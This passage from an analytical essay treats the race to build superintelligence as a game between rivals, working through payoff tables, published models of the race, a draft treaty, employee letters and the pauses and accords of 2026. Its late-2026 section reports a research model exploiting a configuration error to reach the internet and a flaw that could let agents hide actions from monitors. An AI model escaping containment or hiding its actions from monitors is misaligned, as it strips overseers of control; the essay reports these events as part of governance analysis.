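so halting is better if *p* is above about 13% (4/30). Now suppose the rival races. Racing is worth 5 − 25*p* and halting is worth −20*p*, so racing is better by 5(1 − *p*), which is positive unless catastrophe is certain. A developer that halts alone still faces the catastrophe and also gives up its share of the prize.

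The last column of the table shows how confident a developer must be that its rival will halt before halting becomes the better choice.

| Risk if anyone races | Both halt | Race while rival halts | Both race | Halt while rival races | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 8.5 | 3.75 | −1 | never enough |
| 15% | 6 | 5.5 | 1.25 | −3 | 89% |
| 20% | 6 | 4 | 0 | −4 | 67% |
| 30% | 6 | 1 | −2.5 | −6 | 41% |

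In July 2026, Axios called the laboratories' position a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both halted. This description is correct only if the risk is below about 13%. Above that level, each laboratory would halt if it were confident enough that the other would too. At a 15% risk, an 85% chance that the other would halt would not be enough.

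Inspection makes halting much more attractive. Suppose inspectors have an 80% chance of catching a secret racer early enough for the other side to start racing on equal terms. At a 15% risk, cheating a rival who halts is then worth only 2.1 on average (0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 5.5), and halting against a cheat is worth 0.4 instead of −3. The confidence a side needs that its rival will halt falls from 89% to 18%. Even at a 5% risk, halting becomes the better response to a rival who halts, since cheating is now worth only 4.7. The payoffs are only illustrative, but they suggest that two governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is could still agree to halt if they could check on each other.

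### Two models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can move faster by neglecting safety. In the model, disaster becomes more likely when there are more teams and when they are more hostile to one another. More surprisingly, it also becomes more likely when teams know more about one another's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to skimp on safety. The model treats defeat by the most hated rival as being as bad as a catastrophe, so a team that hates its rivals enough has no reason to prefer a safe defeat to a catastrophe.

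Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow a catastrophe to be much worse than defeat, and conclude that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. Their paper has not been through peer review, and two of them work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. In their model, each of two states either pauses, which is perfectly safe, or races with a 15% risk of catastrophe. A state should pause in response to a pausing rival if

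*C* ≥ [*W* / (1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1

*C* is the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of winning safely, and *W* is the winner's advantage, which is 1 if the loser gets nothing. *s* is the chance that a racer's system is safe, *B* is the head start that racing gives, and *P* is the state's chance of winning if both sides go at the same speed. If the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and *B* is 1.5, which is one of the cases they plot, the threshold is about 1.6. By their other formula, *C* must reach about 8.9 before a state should pause even while its rival races.

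Below 1.6, both states race because each fears the other will win. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they pause only if they trust each other, as in the game above. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. If the loser would still get 30% of the value of winning, the lower threshold falls from 1.6 to 0.8, so the broad gains from AI make a moratorium easier to sustain.

An uneven race can end badly for the more careful state. If one state would win 88% of the time at equal speed, the formulas imply that it should pause once *C* reaches about 1.4, whatever its rival does, but that the rival should keep racing until *C* reaches about 3.6. Between those values, a responsible leader stops while a reckless follower tries to overtake it.

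Extinction would surely be more than nine times as bad as winning is good, so according to this model both governments should already have paused. They haven't, perhaps because they think the danger is smaller than 15%. The model can't easily represent that belief, because it assumes that a government gains speed only by accepting risk. If a government thought it could get the same head start with only a 1% risk, the threshold of 1.6 would rise to about 38.

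Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments are growing more worried. They cite the open letters of 2023, the Biden administration's AI order that October and the summit at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 countries signed a declaration on AI's dangers. But President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so American policy has not moved steadily in the direction they describe. They acknowledge that their model ignores the possibility that elections lead a government to act against its country's long-term interest.

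### A draft treaty

If the rivals lack assurance, a treaty would have to provide it. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California published a full draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think that developers are not on track to learn how to control a superintelligence before building one. Their treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers knew how to control it, possibly for decades, while people continued to use existing AI.

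The United States and China would lead a council that other powerful states could join. The treaty would limit the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would remain unrestricted. The limit is strict, since even the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which was far behind the best models by 2026, used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous.

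To check compliance, governments would trace existing AI chips through sales records, electricity use, informers and intelligence agencies, and track new chips from the few factories that can make them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. If each chip does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a hidden cluster of 16 could reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a week, but would take about two years to reach the ban's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP.

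Chips are harder to hide than stocks of germs, so the draft treaty has a better chance of catching cheats than the Biological Weapons Convention does. But the draft's limit on training runs would weaken as algorithms improved. If their efficiency doubled every year, a legal training run in five years could achieve what would take 32 times the limit today. The draft therefore also bans some research, which governments would police partly by interviewing scientists and protecting whistleblowers. Many people would find the research ban harder to accept than a limit on chips, and it would be much harder to enforce.

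Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed treaty has drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead, inspectors might learn secrets, people would miss out on useful AI, and authoritarian governments might abuse the controls. They also say that the political will for it does not yet exist. But they think half-measures would gain little time. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and if only the United States and China paused, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

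### Who wants to slow down

The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI. The institute's own polling found that 64% of Americans agreed that developers should wait until superintelligence is demonstrably safe, but it didn't measure how many would give up anything for the delay.

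James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute objected that a ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China". He cited the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a path to superintelligence and investments of more than $53 billion. This objection is strong if the United States stops alone, but much weaker if the ban also stops Alibaba.

The AI company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026 urged the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They said that the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that nobody could easily predict how much this would speed up progress. By early August the letter had 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's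 chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026).

6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented the employees' letter as a demand to slow AI so that safety work could catch up. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) more accurately describes it as a request for the means to slow AI if that ever becomes necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Companies can easily support a means of slowing AI that nobody has to use yet, so these endorsements are weak evidence that either company would accept a pause. But inspection takes years to develop, so it makes sense to ask for it early, even without knowing whether it will be needed.

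Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted outside evaluators to work inside the laboratories, companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to letting the evaluators in without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei and promised to match Anthropic's commitment, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Altman had said after the July break-ins that developers might have to pace AI to allow "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels".

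ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested the industry as a whole did not need to slow down and gave his company's own delay as an example. Leaving each company to decide when to delay may work for a faulty product that would mainly hurt the company selling it. It works less well for a danger that everyone shares, because a careful company bears all the disadvantages of its delay while its competitors get much of the benefit.

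Trump rejected new restrictions altogether. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that he was reluctant to add others because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In the game above, rejecting restrictions is the right choice for someone who is sure the rival will race, but a poor one if the rival is racing only because it expects the United States to race.

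### What these people think is lagging

Some of the language of 2026 sounds like Ewing's or Bergson's. In a January essay, Amodei called the arrival of powerful AI a rite of passage that would "test who we are as a species" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026) and doubted that our systems "possess the maturity to wield it" (quoted in Quartz). But the systems he named were social, political and technological, so he was not saying that people needed better characters. By June he was claiming that political institutions lag behind, comparing them to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

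Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali (2026), in *The Moral Check*, come closer to the idea of moral lag when they write that computing power must never outpace "our moral capacity to govern it". But they propose institutional safeguards: audits, signatures from responsible people, and automatic gates that block a model's release if it fails a safety test. A company could adopt all of these without its engineers becoming wiser.

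The October 2025 statement and the draft treaty rest mainly on the point that safety work is unfinished. This differs from both kinds of lag in the older argument, because developers could be kind, wise and subject to excellent laws and still not know how to keep a superintelligence under control. Muskets did not pose this problem, since they did more or less what their owners wanted. The history of weapons is therefore relevant to whether rivals can restrain each other, but it is of little help in judging whether engineers can control a machine that acts by itself.

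Researchers can test whether a safety method works, so a pause for safety work could have a clear end, which partly helps the case for slowing AI. The demand for "broad scientific consensus" sets a less clear end point, because a few prominent doubters might keep a ban in force for decades. A pause would also have to reduce the danger from AI faster than other dangers accumulated in the meantime.

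### Whether careful developers should stay ahead

Many people who fear AI still want careful developers to lead. According to Willison, Amodei has warned of authoritarian governments building more powerful models than those built in the United States. Slowing down while keeping an American lead requires either an agreement that also slows China or a lead large enough that American developers could slow down alone and stay ahead. If the lead is about six months, they could use some of that time for safety work without falling behind, but they would fall behind during a pause of several years.

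Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, argues that well-meaning developers should not hold back too much, because others with worse intentions are already racing and good systems might counterbalance bad ones. He compares these developers to the American scientists who built the atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. The comparison supports his argument less than it seems to, because the American project continued after Germany had dropped out of the race. The scientists were right to worry at first, but by the later years of the war Germany had no serious prospect of a bomb. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned in 1944 that Germany had given up, he left the project, but nearly all his colleagues stayed.

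Whether a careful developer should join a race depends on how its entry changes the risk. In the game, a second racer adds no danger. Suppose instead that one racer creates a 15% risk and that a second raises it by forcing both to hurry. If the risk with two racers exceeds 32%, the developer should halt even if its rival races. If the developer would instead reduce the risk, for instance by inventing safety methods that its rivals copy, it should join. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, and people who work at a laboratory have an obvious reason to believe that the safety benefit is.

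### Pauses, promises and talks in late 2026

OpenAI has shown that a leading company can stop for a short time. It paused training after the July break-ins, and again in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The September pause lasted 11 days and covered training and internal use of its most advanced models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out of its closed environments and repaired the flaws they found. It resumed on 1 October.

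The pause had a definite use and lasted only 11 days, about 6% of a six-month lead. It also showed how little outsiders can check. OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed about three weeks earlier. METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that neither group had verified this. A Chinese laboratory deciding whether to match a pause would have had to rely on OpenAI's own account.

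The White House chose voluntary promises over law. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page accord in which the companies agreed to internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains. Officials met the companies again on 3 December and set deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same date.

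None of these commitments sets a pace for AI development. Auditors might catch a repeat of July's break-ins, and they could gain experience that treaty inspectors would need later. But auditors whom the companies choose and pay would give China little assurance.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Such a channel could prevent a misunderstanding like those of the Cold War, but it would not reveal a secret project.

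When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent. He also said AI should not act autonomously in "major" military actions, which leaves room for argument about smaller ones. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a vaguer report from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which said only that Xi wanted the countries to work together to keep AI "under human control". The crises of 1962 and 1983 might have ended differently if computers had made the decisions instead of Arkhipov and Petrov, so the agreement could matter a great deal if both armies keep it.

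It doesn't limit AI development, and Bessent insisted that it had nothing to do with competition. China's account of the summit promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that Beijing had threatened countermeasures against the new American chip limits that same week. In early December, the two presidents were next due to meet at a summit in Miami in the middle of the month. Neither government had publicly offered to slow its own laboratories if the other did the same.
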